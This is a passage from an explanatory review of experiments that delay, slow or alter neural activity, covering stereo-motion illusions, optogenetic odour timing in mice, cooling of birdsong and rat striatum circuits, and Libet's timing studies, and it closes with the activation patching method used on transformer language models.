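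Eye movements could explain the disagreement. Burr and Ross let viewers follow the target with their eyes and judge its depth against a background of stationary dots. Only the target had a delay between the eyes. If the eyes move during the delay, the late image lands on a different part of the retina, which creates a real disparity between target and background. Read and Cumming gave the background the same delay as the target, so that tracking affected both equally. They then measured the illusion by adding real disparity until it cancelled the effect, and found that the illusion was smaller than speed times delay. They tested only themselves and one other person.

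They explained the smaller illusion without joint neurons. In their model, the brain matches each flash in one eye with several flashes in the other and averages the disparities, giving less weight to matches that are further apart in time. Suppose a target moving rightward at 10 degrees per second flashes every 50 milliseconds, and the right eye sees each flash 16 milliseconds late. The two eyes' views of the same flash are 16 milliseconds apart and have no disparity. The right eye's view of one flash and the left eye's view of the next are 34 milliseconds apart and have a disparity of 0.5 degrees, because the target has jumped that far. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, the average disparity is about 0.06 degrees, compared with the 0.16 degrees given by multiplying speed by delay. With a flash every 10 milliseconds, there are more matches to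 average and the result is almost exactly 0.16 degrees, which fits Morgan's finding.

### Separate codes and the same illusion

Later in 2005, Read and Cumming showed in *All Pulfrich-like illusions can be explained without joint encoding* that simulated neurons could do this averaging. Most of their simulated neurons responded to disparity regardless of the direction of motion. A delay weakened these neurons' disparity tuning without changing their preferred disparity. Reading out the whole population still gave the right amount of depth, and joint neurons gave similar results.

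The harder case was visual noise like the "snow" on an untuned television. The noise seems to swirl when one eye sees it late, with the dots in front moving one way and those behind moving the other. The delay creates chance pairings between dots in the two eyes, which could link direction to depth without joint encoding, even though the link looks like strong evidence for it. When the right eye is delayed, pairings with a near disparity tend to go with rightward motion, and pairings with a far disparity with leftward motion. Read and Cumming simulated separate populations of neurons for disparity and motion, and the activity of the two populations was correlated in the same way. They argue that all these illusions could occur even if the brain handled motion and disparity in entirely separate pathways.

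Recordings from monkeys gave Read and Cumming a reason to look for an explanation that did not rely on joint neurons alone. Joint neurons are rare in V1, where most neurons tuned to disparity are not sensitive to motion direction. If joint neurons alone produced the illusion, the brain would have to ignore most of the disparity signals in V1. Read and Cumming's model does not fully describe V1, however. For the flashing target, they gave their model neurons a simpler response over time than real V1 neurons have, because a more realistic response made the standard model of such neurons behave in ways that V1 neurons do not.

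Qian and Ralph Freeman replied in 2009 that a joint process codes these illusions effectively. One argument for their view is that a joint neuron's activity specifies both motion and depth, while a brain with separate codes would still have to work out which motion belongs with which depth. Joint neurons are also common in MT, so their rarity in V1 does not rule them out. But if both models produce the illusion, it cannot show which one the brain uses. Delaying one eye's image changes the input to every neuron that combines the two eyes, joint or not. Krug's experiment with the rotating cylinder is better evidence that the brain uses joint signals, because the current acted mainly on neurons tuned to both motion and depth.

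### Delaying activity in the olfactory bulb

In the sense of smell, experimenters can delay activity inside the brain itself. A mouse's nose contains many types of odour receptor. Sensory neurons with the same receptor type send their fibres to the same small clusters, called glomeruli, near the surface of the olfactory bulb. Mitral and tufted cells then carry the signals to the rest of the brain. An odour activates a particular set of glomeruli one after another over 10 to 200 milliseconds. The order and timing differ from one odour to another, so they carry information about the odour. Experimenters want to know whether the mouse uses that information.

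*Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System* (Rebello, McTavish and colleagues, 2014) used mice whose mitral and tufted cells respond to light. The researchers thinned the bone over the olfactory bulb and projected eight spots of light onto it, four at the front and four at the back. Either all eight spots came on together, or the back four came on later. Each spot stayed on for the same time in both patterns, so the total amount of light was the same. A thirsty mouse got water for licking a spout after the delayed pattern and a drop of salty water for licking after the simultaneous one.

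The experimenters started with a delay of half a second and shortened it as the mice improved. They defined the threshold as the shortest delay at which the mice were right at least 75 per cent of the time. When each pattern appeared once per trial and stayed on for 250 milliseconds, the threshold was 150 milliseconds, although the mice still did better than chance at 50 milliseconds. When the experimenters shortened the spots to 100 milliseconds and showed the pattern about 10 milliseconds after the start of every sniff, the threshold fell to 13 milliseconds.

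It is not clear which change produced the improvement. The mice now got several chances per trial to notice the delay, and each came at a fixed point in the sniff. The 13-millisecond figure also comes from the mice's better days, because Rebello and colleagues left out days when a mouse that had already mastered the task failed to get below 17 milliseconds.

The delayed pattern also lasted longer. If the back spots come on 13 milliseconds after the front ones and every spot lasts 100 milliseconds, the whole pattern takes 113 milliseconds instead of 100. A mouse could use the total duration and ignore the order of the spots.

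To remove this cue, the researchers recorded the bulb of another mouse as it smelled the chemical ethyl butyrate, and turned the recording into a short film of light. They compared it with a static version in which all the points came on and went off together. Both films lasted the same time, and each point received the same total light in both. Four mice could tell them apart, with an average score of 74.8 per cent.

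The researchers also varied the start of each film at random by up to 50 milliseconds to make its position in the sniff a less reliable cue. Two mice tested before and after this change did about as well after it as before. To rule out vision, they shone bright masking lights beside the mice's eyes and fitted a light-tight funnel over the bulb. Finally, they removed the eyes, and the mice performed as well as before.

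The films show that mice can use changes in activity over time when total duration does not help them. The researchers did not measure the 13-millisecond threshold again, so the films do not show that mice can use changes that brief. The camera took only one picture every 40 milliseconds. The static film also held each point at a constant brightness, while the points in the original film brightened and faded, so a mouse might have noticed this difference without comparing one glomerulus with another.

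### Noticing a delay and smelling a difference

Even if the mice detected the delay between glomeruli on every trial, that would not show whether the delay changed the odor they smelled. They might notice the delay but smell the same odor, just as a listener can tell that a pianist struck the notes of a chord slightly apart and still hear the same chord. Or they might smell a different odor, just as changing the order of the notes in a melody produces a different tune.

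This makes it important to separate three claims:

- **Detection:** the animal can learn to respond differently when the delay is present.
- **Recognition:** the delay changes whether the animal treats the activity as a familiar odour.
- **Content:** timing carries the identity of the odour, so a suitable change in timing would turn one odour into another.

Rebello and colleagues' results in mice support the claim about detection. The researchers rewarded the mice for noticing the delay, which the mice could have done whether or not it changed the smell. Rebello and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their film smelled like ethyl butyrate. To find out, they would have had to test whether mice could tell the film from the real odour.

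People can describe what they smell, so Perl, Nahum and colleagues (2020) tested them with real odours in *The contribution of temporal coding to odor coding and odor perception*. They released a short puff of orange and a short puff of cinnamon, with the second starting 300 milliseconds after the first. Eight seconds later, participants smelled the two puffs again, in the same or reverse order, and said whether the second pair smelled the same as the first. They had not been told that each smell had two parts, and nine out of ten did no better than chance.

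The result was similar for a lemony odour and a sulphurous one. Across delays from 75 to 600 milliseconds, 38 of 43 people could not reliably distinguish the two orders. Five more volunteers, who were offered a bonus, did not improve on average with up to 200 practice trials. The equipment did not cause these failures, because in one check the same people averaged 82 per cent correct when one of the sequences contained the same odour twice, and about 55 per cent when only the order differed.

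Perl and colleagues then told new participants that each smell consisted of two odours in a particular order, and performance improved, especially at longer delays. People evidently had the information about order but did not use it until they knew what to look for. When others rated the sequences with words, the ratings for the two orders fell between those for the separate odours and were closer to each other than the ratings for the separate odours were. Participants could therefore detect the order even though it made little difference to the smell.

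Perl and colleagues point out that the same distinction is hard to draw in animals. A mouse that succeeds may smell two different odours, or it may smell the same pair and notice which comes first.

More recent evidence suggests that timing plays a larger role in human smell. Science News Explores' *A single sniff is enough to detect slight odor changes* describes an experiment by Wen Zhou's group, published in 2024, in which more than 200 people took a single sniff while a device released two odours one after the other. People could perceive changes within a fraction of a second. The device timed the odours from the start of the sniff, whereas Perl's equipment released them after a tone, at varying points in the breath, so the failures in Perl's experiment may partly reflect less precise timing. Perl's ratings are still evidence that reversing two odours changes the smell much less than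 replacing one of them would.

### Altering an odour that a mouse has learned

In 2020 Edmund Chong, Monica Moroni and colleagues made the fibres that reach the glomeruli in mice sensitive to light, then trained the mice to recognise a "synthetic odour", a sequence of six spots of light on the bulb. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Interprets Smell like the Notes of a Song*, the mice got water for recognising this sequence and nothing when other glomeruli were active. The researchers then replaced spots in the sequence or changed when they came on, and measured how often the mice still responded as if to the learned sequence.

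Rebello's mice had to notice a delay to get their reward, whereas Chong's had to report whether an altered pattern was still the learned odour. If timing had not affected recognition, Chong's mice could have noticed the change and still treated the altered pattern as the learned odour.

NYU Langone Health's *Manipulating Synthetic Optogenetic Odors Reveals the Coding Logic of Olfactory Perception* (2020), a summary by Chong and Moroni, reports that recognition depended on when each spot came on relative to the others. Shifting the whole sequence within the sniff had little effect. Such a shift changes the time from the start of the sniff to each spot, but not the intervals between spots.

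Changes to spots that came on early also mattered more than changes to late ones. Replacing the first spot reduced recognition by 30 per cent, and replacing the last by 5 per cent. Replacing a spot changes which glomerulus is active, so these figures do not measure the effect of a delay alone. But early spots also mattered more in the model that Chong and colleagues fitted to all their alterations, including the shifts in time.

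The model treats recognition as a comparison with a stored template, which specifies the spots and their times relative to one another. In simplified form, the mismatch between a new sequence and the template is

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆m₆

Here m₁ is how much the first spot differs from the template in place or relative time, and w₁ is the weight given to that difference. Earlier spots have larger weights. The mouse is less likely to recognise the sequence when the total mismatch M is greater. Moving the whole sequence later leaves every m at zero, while delaying a single spot does not.

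This supports the claim about recognition but does not show that timing carries the content of the percept. When recognition drops, the altered pattern may smell like a different odour or like a poor example of the same one. In that respect, the result is more like an impairment than like the shifts in MT, where the experimenters could predict which direction a monkey would report. Dmitry Rinberg, the senior author, told Scientific American that "we have no idea what the mice are actually smelling".

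A stronger test would train mice to give different responses to two synthetic odours made of the same spots in different orders. If gradually changing the first order into the second shifted the mice from one response to the other, that would show that timing determines which odour they report. The mice might still have learned the two orders as arbitrary cues. Training mice only on two real odours, then testing whether sequences copied from those odours produce the matching responses, could help rule this out.

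### Spike number, synchrony and the sniff

Spots of light cover many cells, so they control spikes only roughly. Lerman, Gill and colleagues (2018), in *Precise optical probing of perceptual detection*, used holograms to aim light at 30 chosen cells in the bulb. About half were probably mitral or tufted cells and half were granule cells, which inhibit their neighbours. A 10-millisecond flash added about one spike per cell. Three thirsty mice learned to lick when they detected the flash.

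The researchers then reduced the number of stimulated cells to find the fewest that the mice could detect, which was between about 9 and 20 depending on the mouse. The bulb's output cells produce about 5,000 spikes of their own every 10 milliseconds, so the mice were detecting a very small addition. To check that the mice were not responding to heat or to the sight of the laser, the researchers stretched each laser pulse to more than 15 trillionths of a second. This kept the average power the same but made the light far too weak at any instant to excite the cells, and the mice's performance fell to chance.

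In a 2020 study, Jonathan Gill and colleagues extended the experiment by separately varying the number of spikes, their synchrony (how closely together the cells fired) and their latency (how long after the start of a sniff they fired). Detection depended strongly on synchrony but not on latency. The mice noticed a set of spikes more easily when the cells fired together.

Synchrony could affect the mouse's performance here without carrying any information about the odour. A neuron that receives signals from many cells adds them up over a short time, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire than the same spikes spread out. Spreading the spikes out would then act much like removing some of them. The task also tested only whether the mouse noticed anything, so a change in performance could not show that two patterns smelled different.

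*Decoding olfactory bulb output* (2025) reports a test closer to this question. Mice could tell whether light had produced more or fewer spikes in the bulb's output cells, and whether the cells had fired together or at different times. They could not tell when in the sniff the activity occurred, even when comparing 20 with 120 milliseconds after inhalation began.

This seems to conflict with earlier experiments by Rinberg's group, which Rebello and colleagues cite. In those, mice detected shifts as small as 10 milliseconds relative to the sniff. But the earlier experiments stimulated the sensory neurons that supply the bulb, and the 2025 experiment stimulated the cells that carry signals out of it. The bulb may convert the timing of its input into another difference in its output, such as the number of spikes or which cells fire. If so, a delay before this conversion would change information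 the rest of the brain can use, but the same delay afterwards would not.

Experiments that stimulate the bulb's input also suggest that a mouse can notice that an odour came late without taking it for another odour. In Rinberg's earlier experiments, mice learned to report when in the sniff the input arrived. But in Chong's experiment, moving a learned sequence within the sniff barely affected whether mice recognised it. The two tasks used different patterns of light, so the comparison is imperfect.

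### Why early activity counts for more

The special importance of early spots may come from how the bulb responds to its input. In *Rapid temporal processing in the olfactory bulb underlies concentration invariant odor identification*, Karadas, Gill and colleagues (2025) traced connections between individual glomeruli and mitral and tufted cells in awake mice. The glomeruli active earliest in a sniff were much the same at low and high concentrations of an odour. Cells connected to later glomeruli changed their responses with concentration. The bulb was easy to excite for a short time at the start of each sniff, and the odour then inhibited it for longer.

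Neuroscience News' *50-Millisecond Brain Filter That Decodes Odors*, which covers the version of the study published in April 2026, says that signals in the first 50 milliseconds determined which odour the mice perceived. The study's abstract describes the responses of glomeruli and cells but mentions no test of what the mice perceived. Those responses suggest another explanation of Chong's result. If a late signal reaches cells that the odour has already inhibited, delaying a spot may partly silence its signal. Recognition would then suffer because part of the signal was missing, even if the brain did not use its exact timing.

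*Order code in the olfactory system* compares two theories that give timing different roles. In the first, the order in which glomeruli become active conveys the odour's identity. In the second, called primacy coding, timing determines which receptors belong to the earliest group to respond, and the members of that group convey the odour's identity. Both theories predict that a mouse will stop recognising an odour if an early glomerulus becomes active too late. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes the order of activation within the early group but keeps all its glomeruli early. An order code predicts that this will change the perceived odour, while primacy coding in its simplest form predicts that it will not.

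## What does slowing neural activity show about how time is represented?

Cooling part of the brain by a few degrees slows activity there without stopping it. In *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*, Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021) recommend mild cooling for studying timing, because silencing or stimulating neurons often pushes their activity into a different pattern. Cooling mostly keeps the pattern and stretches it in time. For example, about 30 neurons control the rhythm of a crab's stomach muscles. When experimenters cool these neurons from 23 to 15 °C, the rhythm slows, but each neuron still fires at the same point in each cycle.

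When an animal times an action or judges how long something lasted, the timing of its neural activity is easy to confuse with the time that activity represents. Cooling experiments on birds and rats help separate the two.

### Slowing a bird's song

A male zebra finch sings a phrase, called a motif, that lasts between half a second and a second. It consists of syllables about 100 milliseconds long, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 milliseconds. Two areas of the forebrain help control the song. One, called HVC, sends signals to the other, RA, which drives the neurons that control breathing and the vocal organ. Some researchers had suggested that HVC times whole syllables and RA times the details within them.

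In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) fitted finches with a small electric cooler over HVC. All ten birds sang more slowly, but the sounds themselves hardly changed. The maximum increase in motif length ranged from 16.9 to 44.9 per cent across birds, and motifs lengthened by an average of about 2.8 per cent for each degree of cooling.

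The song slowed at every timescale. Each degree of cooling stretched the details within syllables by 2.9 per cent, the intervals between syllable starts by 3.1 per cent and the intervals between motif starts by 3.2 per cent. If a separate clock outside HVC had started each syllable or motif, cooling HVC would have had little effect on these intervals.

Cooling RA by as much as 10 degrees had no detectable effect of its own on timing in four birds. Their songs slowed slightly, but the RA probe also cooled HVC a little, and that fully accounted for the change. The probe did affect RA's neurons, reducing their spontaneous firing in anaesthetised birds to well under half the normal rate.

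Earlier recordings suggested an explanation. Each HVC neuron that sends signals to RA fires one burst per motif, lasting about 6 milliseconds, and different neurons fire at different moments. Long and Fee propose that these neurons set one another off like a row of dominoes. If there are N steps in the chain and each takes a time d, the whole sequence lasts

T = N·d

Cooling HVC lengthens the delay d between bursts, so every part of the song stretches in proportion. RA only responds to the bursts as they arrive. If cooling RA delays each response by a further time e, RA responds to the first burst at d + e, to the second at 2d + e and to the third at 3d + e. The responses are still d apart, so the song keeps its normal speed.

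The same reasoning counts against the idea that HVC merely relays a sequence produced elsewhere, because cooling a relay would also add only a fixed delay. But HVC might be part of a loop, since RA sends signals to the brainstem, which sends signals back to HVC through the thalamus. If every burst depended on a trip around this loop, cooling RA should also have slowed the song. Long and Fee suggest that the loop acts less often, perhaps linking the end of one syllable to the start of the next.

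The loop might also keep the two halves of the brain in sync. When Long and Fee cooled HVC on only one side, the song slowed less than when they cooled both, but its sounds remained normal. Some parts of the song stretched only when they cooled the left side, and others only when they cooled the right, so the two sides may take turns controlling the timing.

The size of the effect suggests that the song's pace depends largely on how long signals take to travel along nerve fibres. Each degree of cooling slows these signals by about 3 per cent, which is close to the slowing of the song. The delay at a synapse, where one neuron passes a signal to another, is much more sensitive to temperature. Banerjee and colleagues cite other evidence that travel time along fibres within HVC largely determines when its neurons fire.

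The syllable gets longer because the activity producing it takes longer, just as a tune takes longer when a music box turns slowly. This can happen without HVC representing how long the syllable lasts.

### Syllables that break apart

Later experiments suggested that the chain in HVC does not determine all of the song's timing. Zebra finches sing their syllables while breathing out and breathe in briefly between them. Andalman, Foerster and Fee (2011), in *Control of Vocal and Respiratory Patterns in Birdsong*, found that cooling HVC stretched each out-breath evenly. Most in-breaths stretched mainly towards the end, and some looked like a normal in-breath cut off later than usual. HVC may start and stop these in-breaths while brainstem circuits shape them.

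In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013) cooled HVC in seven canaries while recording their songs and the air pressure that drives them. Cooling by up to about 5 degrees stretched the syllables, as in finches, but in the four birds cooled further, some syllables broke into shorter ones. The syllables returned to normal when HVC warmed again.

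One canary repeated a syllable that normally lasted 98 milliseconds. Cooling HVC by 4.7 degrees lengthened the syllable to 112 milliseconds, but when HVC was cooled by 6.6 degrees, the bird sang syllables of only 68 milliseconds. If a chain of activity in HVC controlled the timing of every moment of the song, the extra cooling should have lengthened the syllable further.

Goldin and colleagues explain the change with a model in which HVC sends regular pulses to a breathing circuit with its own rhythm. At normal temperature, the pulses come every 49 milliseconds and the circuit produces one syllable for every two pulses, so each syllable lasts 98 milliseconds. Cooling stretches the gap between pulses to 56 milliseconds and the syllable to 112. Once cooling passes a certain point, the circuit switches to one syllable per pulse. The pulses are then 68 milliseconds apart, so the syllables are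 shorter even though HVC has slowed further.

*A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* (Alonso, Trevisan and colleagues, 2015) offers a different explanation for long syllables. In the model, a group of brainstem neurons starts the syllable by sending a signal along two routes to the neurons that control breathing out. One route is direct, and the other is slower because it goes up through the thalamus to HVC, on to RA and back down. The direct signal produces a short puff of pressure and the indirect signal a longer one, and normally the two merge into a single syllable.

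To simulate cooling, the researchers made HVC's burst start 5 milliseconds later and last 15 milliseconds longer. The pressure then fell further between the two puffs. If it falls below the level needed to produce sound, one syllable becomes two. Lengthening the burst without delaying it stretched the syllable but did not split it.

Alonso and colleagues conclude that a top-down model, in which HVC controls the song through the areas below it, cannot explain the breaking. That is true of a chain that sets all the timing by itself. But the breaking does not show that the circuit is circular, because Goldin's model also produces it without signals returning to HVC. Both models need a second source of timing outside HVC, but they differ in how that source interacts with HVC.

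It is not clear whether finch song would break in the same way. Goldin and colleagues suggest that the finch experiments may not have cooled HVC enough. Andalman and colleagues cooled one finch's HVC by 8.5 degrees and still saw the song stretch, but the two species' songs might break at different temperatures. Mild cooling alone could not have distinguished the models, since they all predict that it stretches the song.

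### Judging how long an interval lasted

A singing bird must produce sounds at the right times, but it need not judge how long anything took. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) studied such judgements in rats. A rat heard two short tones, 0.6 to 2.4 seconds apart. To get water, it had to put its nose into one port if the interval was longer than 1.5 seconds and into another if it was shorter. Rats almost never made a mistake with the shortest and longest intervals, but often did with intervals near 1.5 seconds.

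The researchers recorded from 433 neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Different neurons fired at different points in the interval, so the pattern of activity kept changing without repeating. A decoder could therefore use the pattern at any moment to estimate how much time had passed.

On some trials, this estimate ran ahead of real time, and on others it fell behind. When the rat heard an interval of 1.62 seconds and wrongly called it short, the activity had typically moved more slowly than when the rat correctly called it long. Because the stimulus was identical on these trials, the speed of the activity was related to the rat's judgement and not just to the interval it heard.

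Rats might instead time the interval with their bodies, for example by judging how far they have got through a routine. Striatal activity could then reflect the routine. Gouvêa and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder on video frames from just before the second tone. It was consistently worse than the neural decoder at telling short intervals from long ones. Information about the interval also appeared in the neurons 200 to 400 milliseconds before it appeared in the video.

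They injected three other rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The rats became much less sensitive to differences in duration. As with the injuries to MT, this does not show what the neurons represent. Gouvêa and colleagues acknowledge that the drug might have affected the rats' response to rewards, or their memory of which port meant "long".

### Changing the speed of the striatum

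Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, directly changed the speed of neural activity in the striatum. Their implant could cool the region by about 2.7 or 5.1 degrees, or warm it by about 1.5 degrees.

An initial experiment tested how temperature affects neurons in four anaesthetised rats. Flashes of light excited part of the thalamus, which set off a pattern of activity in the striatum lasting several hundred milliseconds. Cooling stretched the pattern in time and warming compressed it. Stretching or compressing each neuron's response explained the data better than shifting it earlier or later by a fixed amount.

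The researchers then changed the temperature every three minutes while other rats judged intervals. All 11 rats with implants in the striatum answered "short" more often when the striatum was cooler. Six of them had a newer implant that could also warm it, and warming made them answer "long" more often. Their answers changed mostly for intervals near 1.5 seconds.

One measure of the shift is the interval at which a rat is equally likely to answer "short" or "long", which is normally close to 1.5 seconds. In each of the six rats, cooling lengthened this interval and warming shortened it. Cooling by 5.1 degrees lengthened it more than cooling by 2.7 degrees.

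The implant's probes passed through the motor cortex on their way to the striatum. When the researchers heated and cooled the motor cortex in four more rats, the effect on judgements was significantly smaller. This smaller effect seemed to start later, which would fit heat spreading slowly between the motor cortex and the striatum.

Movement does not explain the result either. In one version of the task, the rats had to keep their noses in a central port until the second tone, so they could not time the interval by walking around. Cooling still shifted their judgements. Temperature did not significantly change how quickly the rats reacted to the second tone or how long they took to reach a port. Warming and cooling both slightly reduced the rats' average speed, but shifted their judgements in opposite directions.

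This difference also helps to identify which feature of the neural activity represents time. In the anaesthetised rats, both warming and cooling lowered the neurons' baseline firing rates. If the rats had judged time by the overall level of activity, warming and cooling should have produced the same kind of error. The speed at which the pattern of activity changes is a better candidate, because warming and cooling affected it in opposite ways.

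As in the experiments on MT, the animals earned rewards only for judging the real stimulus. Monteiro and colleagues report that the rats adapted over repeated sessions, and their main analysis uses only the first two sessions. The rats may have learned to treat an earlier point in the pattern as 1.5 seconds. If so, the same neural state would have come to represent a different duration.

The researchers did not record the striatum while they cooled or warmed it during the task, which is the main gap in the evidence. They measured the changes in neural speed in anaesthetised rats, as Robbe and Safaie (2023) note in *Hot times for the dorsal striatum*. The activity that rats use to judge an interval might arise differently from the activity that followed the flashes of light. Still, the temperature changes that slowed or sped up striatal activity in the anaesthetised rats shifted the awake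 rats' judgements in the direction expected from Gouvêa's recordings.

### Why the direction of the error matters

The direction of the error shows how the rats use the activity. Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023) compares warming the striatum to speeding up a clock's hands. Suppose the activity moves at s times its normal speed. After a real interval t, it reaches the point it would normally reach after

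t′ = s·t

The rat answers "long" if t′ is greater than 1.5 seconds. If cooling slows the activity by a tenth (s = 0.9), then after 1.62 seconds the activity has reached only its usual position for 1.46 seconds, so the rat answers "short". If warming speeds up the activity by a tenth (s = 1.1), then after 1.38 seconds it has reached its usual position for 1.52 seconds, so the rat answers "long".

The observed error is what we would expect if the rat judges the interval by how far the neural activity has progressed when the second tone sounds. Other ways of using the activity predict different errors. If the rat judged an interval by how long a particular sequence of activity lasted, cooling would stretch the sequence and make the interval seem longer. If cooling only delayed the brain's response to each tone by the same amount, the time between the two responses would not change, and neither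 would the judgement.

This also explains why slowing neural activity can lengthen a song but shorten a judged interval. The finch sings until the sequence in HVC finishes, so a slower sequence makes the song longer. The rat, unlike the finch, has to use the activity to represent a duration. The experimenter decides when the interval ends, so a slower sequence has not got as far by then, and the rat judges the interval to be shorter.

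### When a touch seems to happen

In the rat, the neural state that represents a 1.5-second interval exists at the moment of the second tone and doesn't have to last 1.5 seconds. An event can also seem to happen at a different time from when the brain represents it. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which the physiologist Benjamin Libet stimulated the brains of awake neurosurgical patients.

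Libet found that weak pulses to the somatosensory cortex had to continue for up to about half a second to produce a feeling in the body. A single pulse to the skin was enough. But stimulating the cortex a few hundred milliseconds after a weak touch could stop the patient from feeling it. Libet concluded that a touch, too, becomes conscious only after about half a second of activity in the cortex.

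If so, touches might be expected to feel late. In 1979 Libet and colleagues tested this by starting a train of pulses to the cortex and applying a brief pulse to the skin about 200 milliseconds later. On Libet's account, patients should become conscious of the cortical pulses 500 milliseconds after the train starts, and of the skin pulse after 700. But patients tended to report that the skin pulse came first.

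Libet proposed that the brain represents the touch as happening when its first signal reached the cortex, 10 to 20 milliseconds after the pulse. He called this backward referral. Pulses to the surface of the cortex do not produce the same early signal, so the brain has no early time to which it could refer the feeling they cause.

To test the proposal, Libet's group stimulated the pathway that carries touch signals up to the cortex. Stimulation there also required a long train of pulses to produce a feeling, but each pulse produced the early signal. Patients reported that the feeling occurred at the same time as a touch delivered at the start of the train, although a shorter train would have produced no feeling. If Libet was right, when the event seemed to happen depended on the early signal and not on when the patient became conscious of the event.

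Patricia Churchland argued in 1981 that the evidence did not establish a half-second delay for ordinary touch. She asked people to say "go" as soon as they felt a touch, and they took about 360 milliseconds on average, including the time to speak. Libet replied that people can respond to a stimulus before they are conscious of it. Later critics, including Gilberto Gomes and Susan Pockett, suggested that weak pulses to the brain take half a second to be felt because their effects build up slowly, which may not be true of a normal touch. The delay the brain has to correct could therefore be much shorter than Libet thought.

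### The time of a representation and the time it represents

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued that backward referral doesn't require anything to travel back in time, because the time at which the brain represents an event can differ from the time it represents the event as having. A letter that arrives on Friday can report that something happened on Monday. Even if a letter about Tuesday's events arrived on Thursday, the reader can still work out the order in which the events happened. Similarly, a late signal in the brain can represent an early event, provided that something in the signal or its effects indicates when the event happened.

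Dennett and Kinsbourne also made a stronger claim, which they illustrated with an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes on a screen, followed by a green spot a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. The brain has no information about the green spot until the second flash arrives, so it must produce the change of colour after that flash and represent it as having happened before.

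It seems this could happen in two ways. People might first experience two separate flashes and then immediately misremember them as a moving spot, or the brain might wait for the second flash before producing any conscious experience of the movement. Dennett and Kinsbourne called the first account Orwellian, after the rewriting of history, and the second Stalinesque, after show trials. They argued that no evidence, including the person's report, could distinguish the two, because consciousness does not happen at one place in the brain that signals reach at a definite moment. On their view, there is no fact about which account is true over such short periods.

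In a commentary published with the article, Ned Block objected that this assumes there is nothing more to experience than its effects on what people can report or do. If there is more, one account could be true even if nobody could find out which. The objection does not affect the simpler point about letters, because on either account the brain represents the colour change as happening at a time when it did not yet have the information that the spot had turned green.

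Other philosophers question how far the point about letters applies to experience. Ian Phillips has defended the view that when one event seems to follow another, we experience them in that same order. A letter can describe Monday's events after Tuesday's, but on this view, if we hear one note as following another, we must experience the earlier note first. The whole experience could still occur later than the notes, and the signals that produce it could reach the brain in a different order.

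A delay in processing may sometimes delay what people perceive. In 1997 Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people patterns whose colour and direction of motion kept changing. People matched each colour with motion that had occurred at a slightly different time, as if they saw a change of colour roughly 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that the brain finishes processing colour before motion, and that people therefore see the colour change first. Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston later argued that people match the wrong moments in the two sequences because of the events they use as time markers. This explanation does not require the brain to process motion more slowly than colour.

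## How are signals altered and traced in artificial networks?

Researchers who study artificial networks, unlike those who study brains, can record every activation on every run and set any of them to an exact value, but they must choose that value. Setting an activation to zero, one form of ablation, removes everything it carried and may leave the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by taking the new value from a run on a different input.

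Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the token's existing vector, so information builds up from layer to layer. The network predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

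### Copying a state from one run to another

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". Ideally they have the same number of tokens, so that each state in one run has a counterpart in the other.
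2. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one internal state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", and repeat the last two steps for every other state of interest.

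A common readout is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers divide the change by the largest change they would expect:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so copying that state moved the output three-quarters of the way from the corrupted result to the clean one. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effects of different states don't have to add up to 1, because a state in a late layer already contains much of what earlier layers computed.

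The choice of prompts determines which information the experiment can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a network completing "The Colosseum is in" has information about the landmark, the language of the prompt and the kind of fact it asks for. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt tests for the language. But patching cannot find a component that does the same thing for both prompts. For example, if the prompts ask which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching may reveal where the network distinguishes the two politicians, but it will miss any component that merely makes the answer a country.

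### Restoring a state and damaging one

An experimenter can also run the procedure in reverse, copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the network needs the clean state to give the right answer, whereas restoring a clean state in the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to bring the right answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example that a component can pass one test and fail the other.

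Suppose a network gives the right answer only if components A and B both have their clean values. Damaging A in a clean run ruins the answer, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong. An experimenter who only restored states would therefore overlook A. If instead either component is enough by itself, restoring A brings the answer back, but damaging A does nothing, because B still has its clean value. In that network, an experimenter who only damaged states would overlook A. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses more generally which interactions an experimenter misses by patching one site at a time.

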